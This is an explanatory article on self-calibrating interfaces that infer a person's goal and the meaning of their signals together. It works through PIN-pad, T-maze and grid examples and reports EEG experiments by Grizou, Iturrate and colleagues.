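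The tests have to use signals that the classifier has not seen. On the strip, four bands fit the labels for the digit 1 perfectly, so accuracy on the training data could not distinguish 1 from 3. A very basic classifier shows what happens with unseen taps. Leave each tap out in turn and give it the colour whose remaining taps have the nearer mean. This gets all six taps right if the digit is 3 and all six wrong if it is 1. (Zero is worse than guessing because removing a tap shifts the mean of its own colour away from it, which matters a lot with only three taps of each.)

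Accuracy can mislead when most of the labels for a goal are the same. If a cursor has mostly moved away from some square, a classifier that always answers "wrong" could be right 90% of the time about that goal without using the signals. Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025) met a similar problem with distances in *Self-Calibrating BCIs*. Their participants kept a face in mind while looking at other faces, and their brain responses reflected each face's distance from the remembered one. For each candidate face, the machine calculates the distance from that face to each face shown on the screen and trains a program to predict those distances from the brain responses.

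A candidate unlike anything shown so far is at nearly the same distance from all the faces, so its distances are easy to predict even if it is the wrong candidate. To correct for this, the machine shuffles the brain responses among the faces, trains again, and divides the error on the shuffled data by the error on the real data. If the responses carry no information about a candidate, the ratio is close to 1 however easy its distances are to predict. The right candidate should have the highest ratio.

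### When the evidence is enough

Overlapping signals never completely rule out a goal, so the machine needs a threshold, as it does when it allows for people pressing the wrong button by mistake.

A fixed threshold for consistency would not work because, as Grizou and colleagues explain, people produce signals of different quality, so a score that is excellent for one person may be poor for another. The machine can only compare the scores of different goals on the same person's signals. In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, it divides each goal's accumulated score by the sum over all goals and stops when one goal's share reaches 99%.

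With the pseudo-likelihood, the machine uses the pairwise comparisons described earlier. For each goal *g*, it calculates

*W*(*g*) = min over *h* ≠ *g* of *P*(*g*) / [*P*(*g*) + *P*(*h*)],

which is the goal's share of the likelihood against its strongest rival. It accepts *g* when *W*(*g*) exceeds 0.9, in other words when *g* is more than nine times as likely as every other goal. On the strip, *W* for the digit 3 is 0.9998.

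Under the pairwise rule, a target can pass a threshold of 0.9 with much less than 90% of the total probability. With 25 possible targets, the leader could be nine times as likely as each of the other 24 and still have only 9/33, or 27%, of the total. The gap is usually smaller because most of the rivals are far behind.

The machine also has to wait until it has enough signals to fit the curves. For signals with *d* features, Grizou and colleagues began calculating after *d* + 10 steps, or 44 steps for the brain recordings. After that, the time to a decision depends on the person and the task. Calibration lasts for a number of trials fixed in advance, which may be too few or more than needed. Self-calibration stops as soon as one goal is far enough ahead, which can happen before the machine has a good map of the person's signals.

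### Why not look for clusters first?

The machine could instead reverse the order and start by sorting the taps into two clusters by position. It would then replay the session twice, once with the first cluster as yellow and the second as grey, and once with the colours swapped, to see which digit fits. This works when the person's taps form two separate clumps, one for each colour, but Grizou gives two cases in which the method fails.

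In the first, all the taps fall in one clump in the middle of the square. The person uses a diagonal boundary through the clump, with grey above it and yellow below. A clustering program has no separate groups to find, and more taps only make the clump denser.

The second case is worse because the taps form two obvious clusters, left and right, that don't match the two colours. The upper half of the square means yellow and the lower half grey, so the boundary between the colours cuts through both clusters. However the machine labels the clusters, it will get the colour wrong for about half the taps. It will either find no convincing digit or settle on the wrong one.

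Hypothetical labelling handles both cases. In Grizou's second example, the labels for the correct digit, 5, split cleanly into top and bottom. The labels for 9 came closest to a left-right split, but one tap on each side had the wrong colour.

This works because the task allows so few labellings. Twenty taps can be coloured yellow and grey in more than a million ways, and a clustering program has to choose among them from the positions alone. The PIN task leaves only ten. If "simple" means that a straight line separates the colours, we can calculate how likely a wrong digit is to look simple by chance. For *n* points in a plane, with no three in a line, exactly *n*² − *n* + 2 of the 2ⁿ possible colourings are simple. When the screens are random, the colours of a wrong digit are nearly coin tosses, so the probability is about (*n*² − *n* + 2)/2ⁿ.

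| Taps | Possible colourings | Separable by a line | Share | Average number of wrong digits that look simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 22 | 69% | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 | 9% | 0.8 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 212 | 0.6% | 0.06 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 382 | 0.04% | 0.003 |

After five taps, most of the wrong digits still have a simple map. By 10 to 15 taps, usually only the right digit still does. This agrees well with the 10 to 20 taps that Grizou tells visitors to expect, although the real program allows curved boundaries and requires one digit to have a clear lead before choosing it.

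### What counts as simple

Whether a map counts as simple depends on the classifier. On the strip, the digit 1 is less implausible under a classifier that gives each tap the colour of its nearest neighbour than under the comparison of means. The nearest-neighbour classifier gets the taps at 3 and 7 right, gets those at 1 and 9 wrong, and ties at 2 and 8. It would work better for someone who really used four bands, but it would need more taps to reject the wrong digits for everyone else.

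The Gaussian measures assume that each meaning produces one cluster of signals. A person who taps at the left and right edges for yellow and in the middle for grey breaks that assumption. The average tap positions for the two colours are nearly the same, so the fitted curves overlap heavily even though the taps themselves are in separate places. A support vector machine with curved boundaries can easily learn this mapping.

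Simplicity also depends on how the machine describes a signal. Grizou's program reduces each sketch to 17 numbers, including where the stroke starts and ends, its length, and how much of it lies in each cell of a three-by-three grid. It first rescales and centres the drawing, so a large circle and a small one look alike, but it does not correct for rotation. As Grizou acknowledges, the program may therefore miss a rule that is simple to the person drawing, such as squares at any angle for yellow and triangles at any angle for grey.

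A network trained on everyday noises turns each second of sound into 128 numbers. Grizou avoided features designed for speech because people may prefer to clap for yellow and snap their fingers for grey. For both sketches and sounds, a program called UMAP then reduces the whole collection to points on a plane. The machine reruns UMAP after every new signal, which causes no problems because it also rescores all the labellings each time.

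Compression loses information, and Grizou calls the treatment of sounds a hack. One reason to compress is that more features generally require more data, and people won't wait long for a digit. With 34 features, a flat boundary can perfectly separate any 35 signals under any labelling, barring coincidences, and it can still do so for half of all possible labellings of 70 signals. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence early on that a labelling is correct.

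The machines that worked with brain signals kept all their features and restricted the shape of the Gaussians they fitted instead. In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, the machine averages each Gaussian's fitted shape with a round one, so that it can't fit every chance pattern in the data. With precautions like this, the number of features mattered much less in Grizou and colleagues' simulations than how distinct the two kinds of signal were.

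### Carrying the labels to the next goal

When the machine copies the winning goal's labels to every hypothesis, as it does with buttons, all the classifiers become identical. As the person starts on the next goal, the hypotheses label the new signals differently again, so the classifiers diverge. A wrong label is now easier to spot, because a yellow tap among twenty grey ones looks out of place from the start.

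Keeping the winning classifier to read all later signals, as after an ordinary calibration, would be simpler, but it can misread them. Grizou gives the example of someone entering the code 2020 who has divided the square into three vertical areas, yellow on the left and right and grey in the middle. While entering the first 2, they happen to tap only the left and middle areas. The machine identifies the digit correctly, but its classifier extends the grey area to the right edge because the nearest known taps are grey.

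For the 0, the person uses the middle and the right. A frozen classifier would label every tap on the right as grey and probably enter the wrong digit. Grizou's program keeps the old labels but still tests all ten digits. If the digit is 0, the new taps on the right are all yellow and form their own neat area, whereas under the other digits their colours are mixed. Five new taps are enough to identify the 0 and correct the map.

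As the shared labels accumulate, each new signal changes the classifiers less, until the hypotheses have practically the same map from signals to meanings and the machine works like a calibrated one.

The overlap measure handles this transition badly. After a hundred signals with shared labels, a few new ones hardly move the fitted curves, so the scores of all the goals stay close together for a long time. Grizou and colleagues therefore used it only for the first goal. For later goals, the machine multiplies each goal's probability by the probability of the new signal under that goal's curves, much as a calibrated interface would, but keeps refitting the curves. The pseudo-likelihood doesn't need this switch, which was one reason for developing it.

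### When the signals change

Brain signals change slowly over a session and also depend on the task, so an old signal may be correctly labeled but no longer resemble what the person produces. Refitting the curves after every signal accounts for small changes, but a large stock of old signals would outweigh the new ones. The machine in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* therefore keeps only the last 250 signals, which is about twelve and a half minutes of use at one move every three seconds.

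The live runs in that paper lasted 200 moves each, too short to fill the window. To test a sudden change, Grizou and colleagues simulated sessions with recorded brain signals and switched to recordings from a different task after 400 steps. The machine recovered if a classifier trained on the old signals still classified more than 70% of the new ones correctly. For bigger changes, they suggest that starting from scratch may be better than adapting.

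A shorter window would follow changes faster, but it would also discard labels that are still useful, because the method separates stale labels from good ones only by age.

### After a wrong first goal

Choosing the wrong goal does more harm when it shares fewer labels with the right one. On the strip, choosing 1 instead of 3 would give the taps at 1 and 9 the wrong colours and leave the other four correct. On the grid, mistaking the target for the square next to it makes few labels wrong, because most moves are right for both squares or wrong for both.

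The worst case is a wrong goal under which every signal gets the opposite of its correct label. This reverses the whole map, as the slip on the PIN pad reversed the two buttons.

In Iturrate and colleagues' experiment with eight people, the cursor sometimes went to the wrong target, but for every person more than 90% of the labels were still correct. For five of them, a classifier trained on these labels was about as accurate as one trained on the true labels. For the other three, its accuracy was 8.41% lower on average.

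The person can see that the cursor has stopped on the wrong square but has no separate channel for reporting this to these machines. Grizou and colleagues' machine moves on to the next goal the same way whether it has failed or succeeded. With a sliding window, the wrong labels drop out after another 250 signals, provided the machine identifies the later goals correctly.

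## What consistency cannot tell apart, and how the machine chooses its next step

Some goals fit everything a person does, however long the machine watches. Suppose a faulty PIN pad gives the digits 1 and 2 opposite colours on every screen. The person wants to enter a 1, and presses the left button to mean yellow and the right button to mean grey.

| Screen | Colour of 1 | Colour of 2 | Button pressed |
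|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yellow | Grey | Left |
| 2 | Grey | Yellow | Right |
| 3 | Grey | Yellow | Right |
| 4 | Yellow | Grey | Left |

Either the person wants a 1 and left has always meant yellow, or they want a 2 and left has always meant grey. Neither reading contains a contradiction, and more presses will never produce one, because each mapping is the other with the colours swapped. If the colours had been printed on the buttons, the first press would have shown which digit the person wanted.

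A pad that always gave 1 and 2 the same colour would be no better, because both digits would fit under the same mapping and printed colours wouldn't help.

Both cases follow from one condition. Let *c*ᵢ(*g*) be the meaning that goal *g* calls for in the *i*-th context. The machine can't separate *g* from another goal *h* if some fixed relabelling π of the meanings gives

*c*ᵢ(*h*) = π(*c*ᵢ(*g*)) for every context *i* so far.

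With two meanings, π either leaves them unchanged or swaps them. The condition is enough because, if a mapping fits *g*, relabelling its meanings with π makes it fit *h*. A mapping *m* that fits *g* satisfies *m*(*b*ᵢ) = *c*ᵢ(*g*) for every press, and applying π to both sides gives π(*m*(*b*ᵢ)) = *c*ᵢ(*h*).

This is why an unmarked pad has to show any two candidates both in the same colour and in different colours.

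A relabelling can also merge two meanings into one, so a goal that always calls for the same meaning is consistent with any sequence of actions. For example, if some digit stayed yellow on every screen, the machine could never reject it, because the presses would always fit a person whose buttons all mean yellow.

### Opposite corners of a grid

Iturrate and colleagues encountered mirrored readings in their brain-controlled grid, where a person silently judges each move of a cursor. Suppose two possible targets are in opposite corners, bottom left and top right. Every move is correct for one target and wrong for the other. If the cursor never stays in place, the machine can swap "correct" and "wrong" in its model of the brain signals and get the same likelihood for the opposite corner.

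The cursor had a fifth action, displaying concentric circles to show that it had reached the target. Doing this in the middle of the grid is wrong whichever corner the person wants, so their response there is an example of "wrong", which breaks the symmetry between the two corners.

Iturrate and colleagues added a second safeguard, which relies on responses to errors having more power on average than responses to correct moves. For each target, the machine divides the average power of the signals labelled "wrong" by that of the signals labelled "correct" and multiplies the target's pseudo-likelihood by the result. If error responses have 1.5 times the power, the right corner's pseudo-likelihood is multiplied by 1.5 and its mirror image's is divided by 1.5, which makes the right corner 2.25 times as likely as its mirror image. The machine applies this factor only once, however many signals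 it has, so the advantage doesn't build up. Power alone would give odds of nine to one only if error responses had three times the power of the others.

### A button for every combination

Better screens would fix the faulty pad, but Grizou describes a way to defeat even a pad whose screens are perfectly varied. The person concentrates on two digits, say 0 and 1, and uses a different button for each combination of their colours.

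| Button | Colour of 0 at every press | Colour of 1 at every press |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yellow | Yellow |
| B | Yellow | Grey |
| C | Grey | Yellow |
| D | Grey | Grey |

If the digit is 0, then A and B are yellow and C and D are grey. If it is 1, then A and C are yellow and B and D are grey. Each button has only one colour under either digit. In Grizou's demonstration, the pad easily rejected digits such as 2 and 3 but still could not distinguish 0 from 1 after 36 clicks. Dividing the blank touch square into four areas has the same effect.

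Here, 0 and 1 share a colour on some screens and differ on others, so no single swap connects them. But they always match when the person presses A or D, and always differ when the person presses B or C. A wrong digit therefore stays consistent with the presses if each button has a fixed relabelling, even if the relabelling differs between buttons. Someone who wants a 0 can press either of two yellow buttons, and this person chooses between them by the colour of the 1.

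Grizou asks whether someone who does this knows which digit they are entering. It could happen by luck, but if the screens were random and the person pressed each of four buttons nine times, the probability that a particular wrong digit would remain consistent with all 36 presses would be about one in a billion.

The trick extends to more digits if there are enough buttons. Three digits have eight colour combinations, so someone with nine buttons can keep three digits consistent indefinitely. Four digits would take sixteen buttons. There are only 252 ways to colour five of the ten digits yellow and five grey, so with 252 buttons a person could reserve one for each possible screen, and all ten digits would stay consistent indefinitely.

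At that point an action simply reports which context the person is in and carries no information about the goal. The same thing happens with two buttons if their meanings may change from screen to screen, because the machine can then explain any press under any digit by supposing that the button had the right colour at the time. Consistency can rule out goals only if the machine restricts the mappings it will consider, so that a person can't have a separate rule for every context. On the pad, the restriction is that there are nine buttons and each has one fixed colour. On the touch square, where a person could in principle mark out 252 small areas, the classifier's preference for simple boundaries does the same job. (Inverse reinforcement learning has a version of this problem, in which a sufficiently flexible planner makes any reward function fit any behaviour.)

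### The T-shaped world

The machine can't control the person's habits, but it does choose the contexts. Grizou and colleagues use a small T-shaped maze to show how it should choose them. A robot knows that the person wants it to go to one end of the crossbar but doesn't know which end. After each move, the person signals whether the move was right. The signals in the paper are points on a plane, but this example uses two words. Suppose the person wants the left end and uses "dog" for correct and "cat" for wrong.

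| Move | If the goal is the left end | If the goal is the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Left along the bar | Correct | Wrong |
| Right along the bar | Wrong | Correct |
| Up the trunk | Correct | Correct |
| Down the trunk | Wrong | Wrong |

A robot that understood the words would stay on the bar, the only place where the correct move depends on the goal. Hearing "dog" after one move to the left would be enough to identify the goal. If the robot doesn't know the words, it can't identify the goal from moves on the bar alone. It hears "dog" after moving left and "cat" after moving right, which fits a goal at the left end if "dog" means correct and a goal at the right end if "dog" means wrong.

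In the trunk, the robot has the opposite problem, because it can learn both words without learning anything about the goal. Moving up is correct for both goals, so a "dog" after that move must mean "correct."

The robot can identify the goal by combining a move in the trunk with a move along the bar. If it has heard "dog" once after moving up and once after moving left, the goal is the left end. On the PIN pad, a move along the bar corresponds to a screen where two candidates have opposite colours, and a move in the trunk corresponds to a screen where they have the same colour.

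The machine's task would be simpler if it could always learn the words first and then look for the goal. It can do this in the trunk, where a move means the same thing whatever the goal is. Grizou and colleagues point out that most settings, including their grid of 25 squares, have no such moves. On the PIN pad, an all-yellow screen would work, since any button pressed would have to mean yellow. But the pad that McConkey and colleagues built always shows five digits in each colour, so a press that teaches the machine about a button for pairs of digits that share a colour also tests the pairs that don't.

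### A rule for choosing the next move

The useful moves in the T are those where the two goals predict different words. Whether they predict different meanings doesn't matter by itself, as the next table shows.

| Moves so far | Next move | Word expected if the goal is the left end | Word expected if the goal is the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only along the bar | Left | "Dog" | "Dog" |
| Only along the bar | Up | "Dog" | "Cat" |
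| Only in the trunk | Up | "Dog" | "Dog" |
| Only in the trunk | Left | "Dog" | "Cat" |

After moves along the bar only, the two goals come with opposite dictionaries. A move to the left also has opposite meanings under the two goals, so the robot expects "dog" under either one. A move up has the same meaning under both goals, so the opposite dictionaries lead to different expected words. After moves in the trunk only, the dictionaries are the same, so the robot needs a move whose meaning differs between the goals to tell them apart.

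Grizou and colleagues turn this into a number. For each goal *g*, the machine works out how probable a signal *e* would be after move *a* in state *s*:

*J*(*g*) = ∑ₖ ∑ₗ *p*(*e* | *k*, θ) · *p*(*k* | *l*, θ) · *p*(*l* | *s*, *a*, *g*).

This is one factor of the pseudo-likelihood, applied to a signal that the person has not given yet, with θ fitted separately for each goal. The machine then computes the variance of *J*(*g*) across the goals, weighting each goal by its current score *W*(*g*), so that goals it has practically ruled out hardly count. Finally, it averages the variance over a set of possible signals:

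*U*(*s*, *a*) = average over *e* of Var[*J*(*g*)].

Comparing the full predicted distributions for every move would take too much computing, so the machine uses past signals as stand-ins for future ones. In the simulations, it drew 20 past signals at random each time.

Suppose the person in the T makes no mistakes and both goals have equal weight. When both goals predict "dog", the word has probability 1 under each, so the variance *U* is 0. When one predicts "dog" and the other "cat", the probabilities are 1 and 0, so *U* is 0.25. A robot that has only moved along the bar therefore gives a move up a score of 0.25 and another move to the left a score of 0. If one judgement in ten is wrong, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and the higher score falls to 0.16.

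The informative move may be several steps away, as when the robot is at the end of the bar and needs to reach the trunk. So the machine treats *U* as a reward and plans a route that collects as much of it as possible, a standard technique called an exploration bonus. Once a goal passes the confidence threshold, the machine stops using the bonus and heads for the goal.

### What remains when the mapping is known

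If the machine already knows the mapping, θ is the same for every goal. Suppose there are two meanings and the classifier needs no correction. Write *f*₁(*e*) for the probability of the signal when the person means "correct", *f*₀(*e*) for its probability when they mean "wrong", and *q*(*g*) for the probability that a person with goal *g* would judge the move correct. Then

*J*(*g*) = *f*₀(*e*) + *q*(*g*) · [*f*₁(*e*) − *f*₀(*e*)],

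and since only *q*(*g*) varies between goals,

Var[*J*(*g*)] = [*f*₁(*e*) − *f*₀(*e*)]² · Var[*q*(*g*)].

The squared bracket does not depend on the move. Its average over the same set of signals is a constant that multiplies every move's score, so the machine chooses the move with the largest Var[*q*(*g*)]. This variance measures ordinary uncertainty about the task, and it is largest for the move whose meaning depends most on the goal. Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer used a measure of this kind in 2011.

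On a pad with printed colours, *q*(*g*) is 1 for yellow digits and 0 for grey ones. If a share *p* of the remaining candidates is yellow, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at one half. The rule therefore splits the candidates as evenly as possible, which is already a sensible way to colour such a pad.

### Choosing the colours of the digits

Roth, Richter and Freidinger's original pad used a fixed sequence of colourings that was sure to identify the digit. McConkey and colleagues replaced that sequence with the planning strategy of Grizou and colleagues, which chooses the next colouring based on the presses so far. Planning is easier for the pad than for the robot because the pad can show any of the 252 colourings immediately, whereas the robot has to travel.

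Planning would have saved a press in the earlier example with four digits. After three presses, 1 and 3 were both still possible, with opposite mappings, so the two hypotheses predicted different buttons only if the digits had the same colour. The fourth screen gave 1 and 3 different colours. A planner would have skipped it and shown a screen like the fifth, which gave them the same colour, and the person would have finished in four presses.

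With only two unmarked buttons, not knowing the mapping adds exactly one press if the screens are well chosen and the machine may assume that the buttons have different colours. The first press reveals nothing. After that, pressing the same button again means that the digit has the same colour as on the first screen, and pressing the other button means that its colour has changed. Each later press therefore answers a yes-or-no question about the digit, as it would on an ordinary pad. The first of these questions can't split the ten digits in half, because every screen has five digits of each colour, so the number of digits that change colour must be even. It can split them into four and six, though, and the average is still 3.4 presses after the first, or 4.4 in all.

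On the nine-button pad, the machine can choose what the screen shows but not which button the person presses, so even the best colouring doesn't help when the person presses a button they haven't used before.

The number of possible goals also sets a minimum number of clicks, even when the mapping is known. Grizou gives the example of entering letters instead of digits, which takes more clicks because 26 letters require up to five yes-or-no answers. In a maze or a video game, identifying the goal can take much longer, because the machine may have to make a long series of moves to reach the one place where two goals imply different meanings for the person's action.

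### Greedy, random and planned moves

Grizou and colleagues compared four ways of choosing moves in a simulated grid of 25 squares, any of which could be the target. The agent could move in four directions or stay still. The simulated person misjudged one move in ten and gave signals with 30 features, drawn from two overlapping Gaussian distributions. They repeated the simulation 100 times with different signals, for at most 500 steps each time, and counted the steps until the agent had identified and reached its first target.

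| Strategy | How the agent moves before it is confident | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Towards the most probable target | Rarely told the targets apart |
| Task-only uncertainty | To where the meaning depends most on the target | Worse than joint planning |
| Random | Any move | Quite efficient |
| Joint uncertainty | To where the expected signal differs most between targets | Best |

The greedy agent probably fails for the same reason that a digit which is always yellow can't be rejected. When the agent heads for a square, all its moves are correct if that square is the target. The labelling for that target then contains hardly any "wrong" signals to compare with the "correct" ones, and the agent adds few more as it keeps heading for the square.

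Task-only planning has the same weakness as the robot that stays on the bar of the T. It chooses moves that are correct for some targets and wrong for others, which would be ideal if the agent understood the signals. Grizou says in a later summary that telling tasks apart and telling mappings apart often require opposite actions, and that planning on task uncertainty alone performs poorly.

Random movement does well on an open grid because, over a few dozen steps, the agent moves both towards and away from nearly every square. For most pairs of targets, it therefore collects both judgements that agree and judgements that differ. When the targets are opposite corners, every move has opposite meanings, but the agent stays put about one time in five, which usually breaks the symmetry. Grizou also reports good results from an agent that was greedy half the time and random the other half.

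So the comparison is weaker evidence for careful planning than the ranking suggests. Grizou and colleagues expected a bigger difference in a complicated maze, where a random walk might take a very long time to reach an informative place, but left that for future work. The comparison also doesn't show which strategy carries out a task best, because all four agents switched to the same direct route once they were confident.

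Exploration can also cause problems that don't appear with simulated people. An agent will sometimes move away from the target to gather information, and Iturrate and colleagues suspect that this confused some of the people in their live experiment. Exploration can change the person's signals too, because it affects how often the machine is wrong. A cursor that moves at random is wrong about 80% of the time, whereas a calibration session for error responses normally keeps errors at 20% to 30%, a range that has tended to produce brain signals that are easier to classify. The planner doesn't account for this effect, since it treats the person's signals as independent of the error rate.

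### When the person's goal is not on the list

Better contexts can't help the machine if its list of goals leaves out the right one. The simulations by Grizou and colleagues always used a target from the list, so they don't show what happens when the target is missing, but the decision rules make that fairly clear.

If a programming error leaves 9 off the list of digits and a person wants a 9, each of the nine listed digits will eventually contradict the presses. But the pseudocode by McConkey and colleagues stops as soon as at most one digit is left, so the machine enters the last remaining digit even if the next press would have eliminated it. If every informative press has an even chance of eliminating each digit, independently of the others, this happens about 72% of the time. In the other 28% of cases, one press eliminates all the remaining digits, and the empty list shows that something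 is wrong.

The pad could catch most of these errors by asking for a few more presses once only one digit is left. A wrong digit would have a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five more informative presses. Everyone would have to make those presses, though, and a contradiction could also come from a person who wants a listed digit but hit the wrong button.

With brain signals, the list never becomes empty. The score *W* only compares goals with one another, so a goal that fits badly can still score high if the others fit worse. Suppose the best listed goal makes each signal 2% more likely, on average, than its closest rival does. After 111 signals it is nine times as likely as the rival and passes the threshold of 0.9, and there is no way to tell from the score that both goals are wrong.

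A person who changes their mind halfway creates the same problem, since no single target on the list matches what they did. Iturrate and colleagues advise users not to switch targets before the cursor arrives, because switching could greatly delay the decision and spoil the labels. They suggest that the machine could model two targets instead of one, but this makes the list much longer. If the machine also has to work out when the switch occurred, 100 signals on a grid of 25 squares allow 25 × 24 × 99 = 59,400 possibilities, each with its own labelling.

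If the machine knows roughly how often people slip on the button pad, it could notice when even its best goal fits poorly. It can add an eleventh hypothesis, "none of these digits", under which each press is equally likely to agree or disagree with any colour the button might have. Under this hypothesis, five presses of a button have a probability of 1/32, or 0.031. If people slip once in twenty presses, a digit for which all five presses agree scores 0.387, about twelve times higher. If one of the five disagrees, the digit scores 0.020 and "none" is slightly ahead. If two disagree, "none" is ahead by a factor of about 28.

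The comparison works because the slip rate is fixed in advance. For brain signals, the machine has to learn how noisy the person is from the same data, and a person with noisy signals and a listed goal can look the same as a person with clear signals whose goal isn't listed. Suppose a good classifier could read one person's signals with 95% accuracy, but the closest listed goal labels only 80% of them correctly. Even a classifier that had found the true boundary would agree with those labels only 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20). Someone whose signals can be read with 77% accuracy would produce the same figure with the correct goal.

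Shuffling the signals, as in the experiment with remembered faces, would show whether the best goal's labels are related to the signals at all. This would reveal that the person's goal is missing from the list if it has nothing in common with the listed goals, but not if it is a square whose neighbour is listed, because the neighbour's labels are mostly right. If the machine has already completed several goals with the same person, its accuracy on those goals is a better standard of comparison. If it could predict the person's signals with 90% accuracy for the earlier goals but only 77% for the best current one, either the signals have changed or the person wants something that isn't on the list.

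## Experiments with speech, brain signals and PIN entry

In *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions* (2013), Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer first tried hypothetical labelling on a robot that picked up and put down cubes. The teacher had an arrangement of the cubes in mind and spoke to the robot in words whose meanings had not been programmed into it. The teacher used these words either to judge the robot's moves as good or bad or to give it directions such as left and right.

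The results come from simulations that combined recorded speech with a model of the robot's task, although a video shows Grizou teaching the robot aloud. The recorded speech varied as real speech does, but it couldn't capture how a teacher reacts to a robot that seems not to understand, for instance by speaking more slowly or switching to another word.

The simulated robot learned the arrangement and the meanings of the words at the same time. How quickly it learned depended on the classifier and on how it chose its moves. It learned a second arrangement much faster by reusing the labels from the first.

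Even a robot that understands some of the teacher's words from the start learns more efficiently if the teacher also uses words it doesn't know. Each possible arrangement implies a meaning for an unknown word, so the robot can reject an arrangement under which the teacher would have used the word inconsistently.

### Brain responses to a machine's mistakes

The experiments of 2014 and 2015 used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures small voltages through electrodes on the scalp, to detect error-related potentials. These signals occur when the outcome of an action differs from what the person expected. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, reviewed more than a decade of work on them and found consistent evidence that a computer can detect them from a single occurrence, without averaging over many repetitions.

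*Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* explains that people produce these responses after their own mistakes and when they watch or use a machine that makes a mistake. A person can therefore steer a machine by watching and judging its moves, without giving it commands.

With brain signals, the consistency assumption depends more on the person's physiology and attention than on their willingness to stick to a rule. This is because people can't choose what their brain's response to an error looks like, as a teacher who speaks can choose between "dog" and "cat".

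When Iturrate and colleagues averaged the recordings from their eight participants, the responses to wrong moves had a larger positive peak about 400 milliseconds after the move and a larger negative one at about 600. Single responses are much less distinct, and classifiers trained on the correct labels reached an average accuracy of only 68%.

The 34 features mentioned earlier are 17 voltage readings from each of two electrodes, covering the half-second that starts 200 milliseconds after the move.

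### Simulated sessions

Simulations let researchers vary the quality of the signals, which they can't do with live users. In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, Grizou and colleagues measured quality as the accuracy of a classifier trained on the correct labels. They began with artificial signals and gave the machine 500 steps on the grid of 25 squares.

When the quality was below 60%, the machine never became confident of a target within the 500 steps. Above 90%, it completed more than 30 targets on average.

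The failure below 60% accuracy has more to do with the signals than with the missing calibration, because a calibrated machine would also struggle there. Identifying one of 25 targets takes log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. If a machine receives only "correct" or "wrong" from a classifier that is right 55% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.007 bits, so the machine needs more than 600 answers even if the classifier is calibrated from the start. At 80% accuracy, an answer can carry 0.28 bits, and 17 answers could be enough in principle.

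The machine rarely chose a wrong target first. Grizou and colleagues counted nine such mistakes in all their simulations with artificial signals.

Grizou and colleagues then used EEG signals from an earlier experiment in which people had watched a device move and judged its movements. When signal quality was above 90%, the machine completed about 20 targets in 500 steps. For comparison, they simulated systems that used the first 200, 300 or 400 steps for calibration and did not update their classifiers afterwards. The table shows how often each kind of system got its first target right. The ranges cover the three calibration lengths.

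| Quality of the EEG signals | First target right after calibration | First target right with self-calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 23–50% | 100% |
| 60–70% | 31–41% | 100% |
| 70–80% | 32–55% | 100% |
| 80–90% | 53–57% | 100% |
| 90–100% | 73–76% | 100% |

The 100% in the first row may rest on few decisions, since the machine made none at all with artificial signals of that quality.

The calibrated systems did surprisingly badly, and a shortage of calibration data can't fully explain why. Grizou and colleagues say that a shorter calibration gives a poorer classifier and therefore more mistakes. But in the two best groups, going from 200 to 400 calibration steps changed the result by no more than four percentage points, and about a quarter of first targets were wrong even with excellent signals. These systems may also have settled on a target too quickly once calibration ended.

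Over 500 steps, a system calibrated for 200 steps reached about as many correct targets as the self-calibrating machine, but it also reached many wrong ones. A system calibrated for 400 steps had only 100 steps left for reaching targets.

### Twelve people and a cursor

In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, Grizou and colleagues tested the idea live with four people aged 25 to 28. Each person completed five runs of 200 moves, with one move every three seconds and a new random target for each run.

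The machine identified the right target in all 20 runs. This took 85 moves on average (range 47 to 157), or a little over four minutes. The four people averaged 67, 77, 100 and 97 moves. Later runs were hardly faster than earlier ones, as expected if the machine started each run from scratch. Calibration for this kind of signal normally takes 300 to 600 examples, depending on the person.

Twenty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level, and that calculation treats five runs by the same person as independent. The runs also tested only whether the machine could find a first target, not how well it would have continued from one target to the next.

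Iturrate and colleagues tested this in 2015 with eight people, using the pseudo-likelihood described earlier. Each session lasted 500 moves, or about 50 minutes with a rest after every ten moves. Whenever the cursor reached a target, whether or not it was the right one, the person received a new target.

The machine needed 165 moves on average to reach its first target, or about 15 minutes including rests. Later targets took about 60 moves each. For comparison, Iturrate and colleagues used signals from the same sessions to simulate an ordinary calibration that ran until the classifier stopped improving. They averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

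| Person | Moves to first target, live | Right targets, live | Wrong targets, live | Calibration moves, simulated | Right targets, simulated | Wrong targets, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 16 | 2 | 213 | 10.3 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 131 | 9 | 1 | 246 | 5.5 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 265 | 3 | 1 | 190 | 1.8 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 232 | 2 | 2 | 101 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 132 | 5 | 3 | 234 | 2.6 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 142 | 10 | 0 | 300 | 4.6 | 0.09 |
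| 7 | 79 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 240 | 6 | 0 | 252 | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| Average | 165 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 202 | 4.0 | 0.10 |

All eight people reached more correct targets with self-calibration than in the simulation, almost entirely because they could start earlier. The self-calibrating system reached 1.4 correct targets per hundred moves over the full 500 moves. The simulated system reached 1.3 per hundred, but had only about 298 moves left after calibration. The earlier start would matter less in a much longer session.

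Self-calibration also made more mistakes. Of the 67 targets that the live system reached, 12 (18%) were wrong, compared with about 2.5% in the simulation. Iturrate and colleagues suggest that self-calibration had more chances to fail because it reached more targets, but this can't explain much, since the share of errors was also higher. Another of their suggestions, that the classifier is still unstable during the first few targets, fits better.

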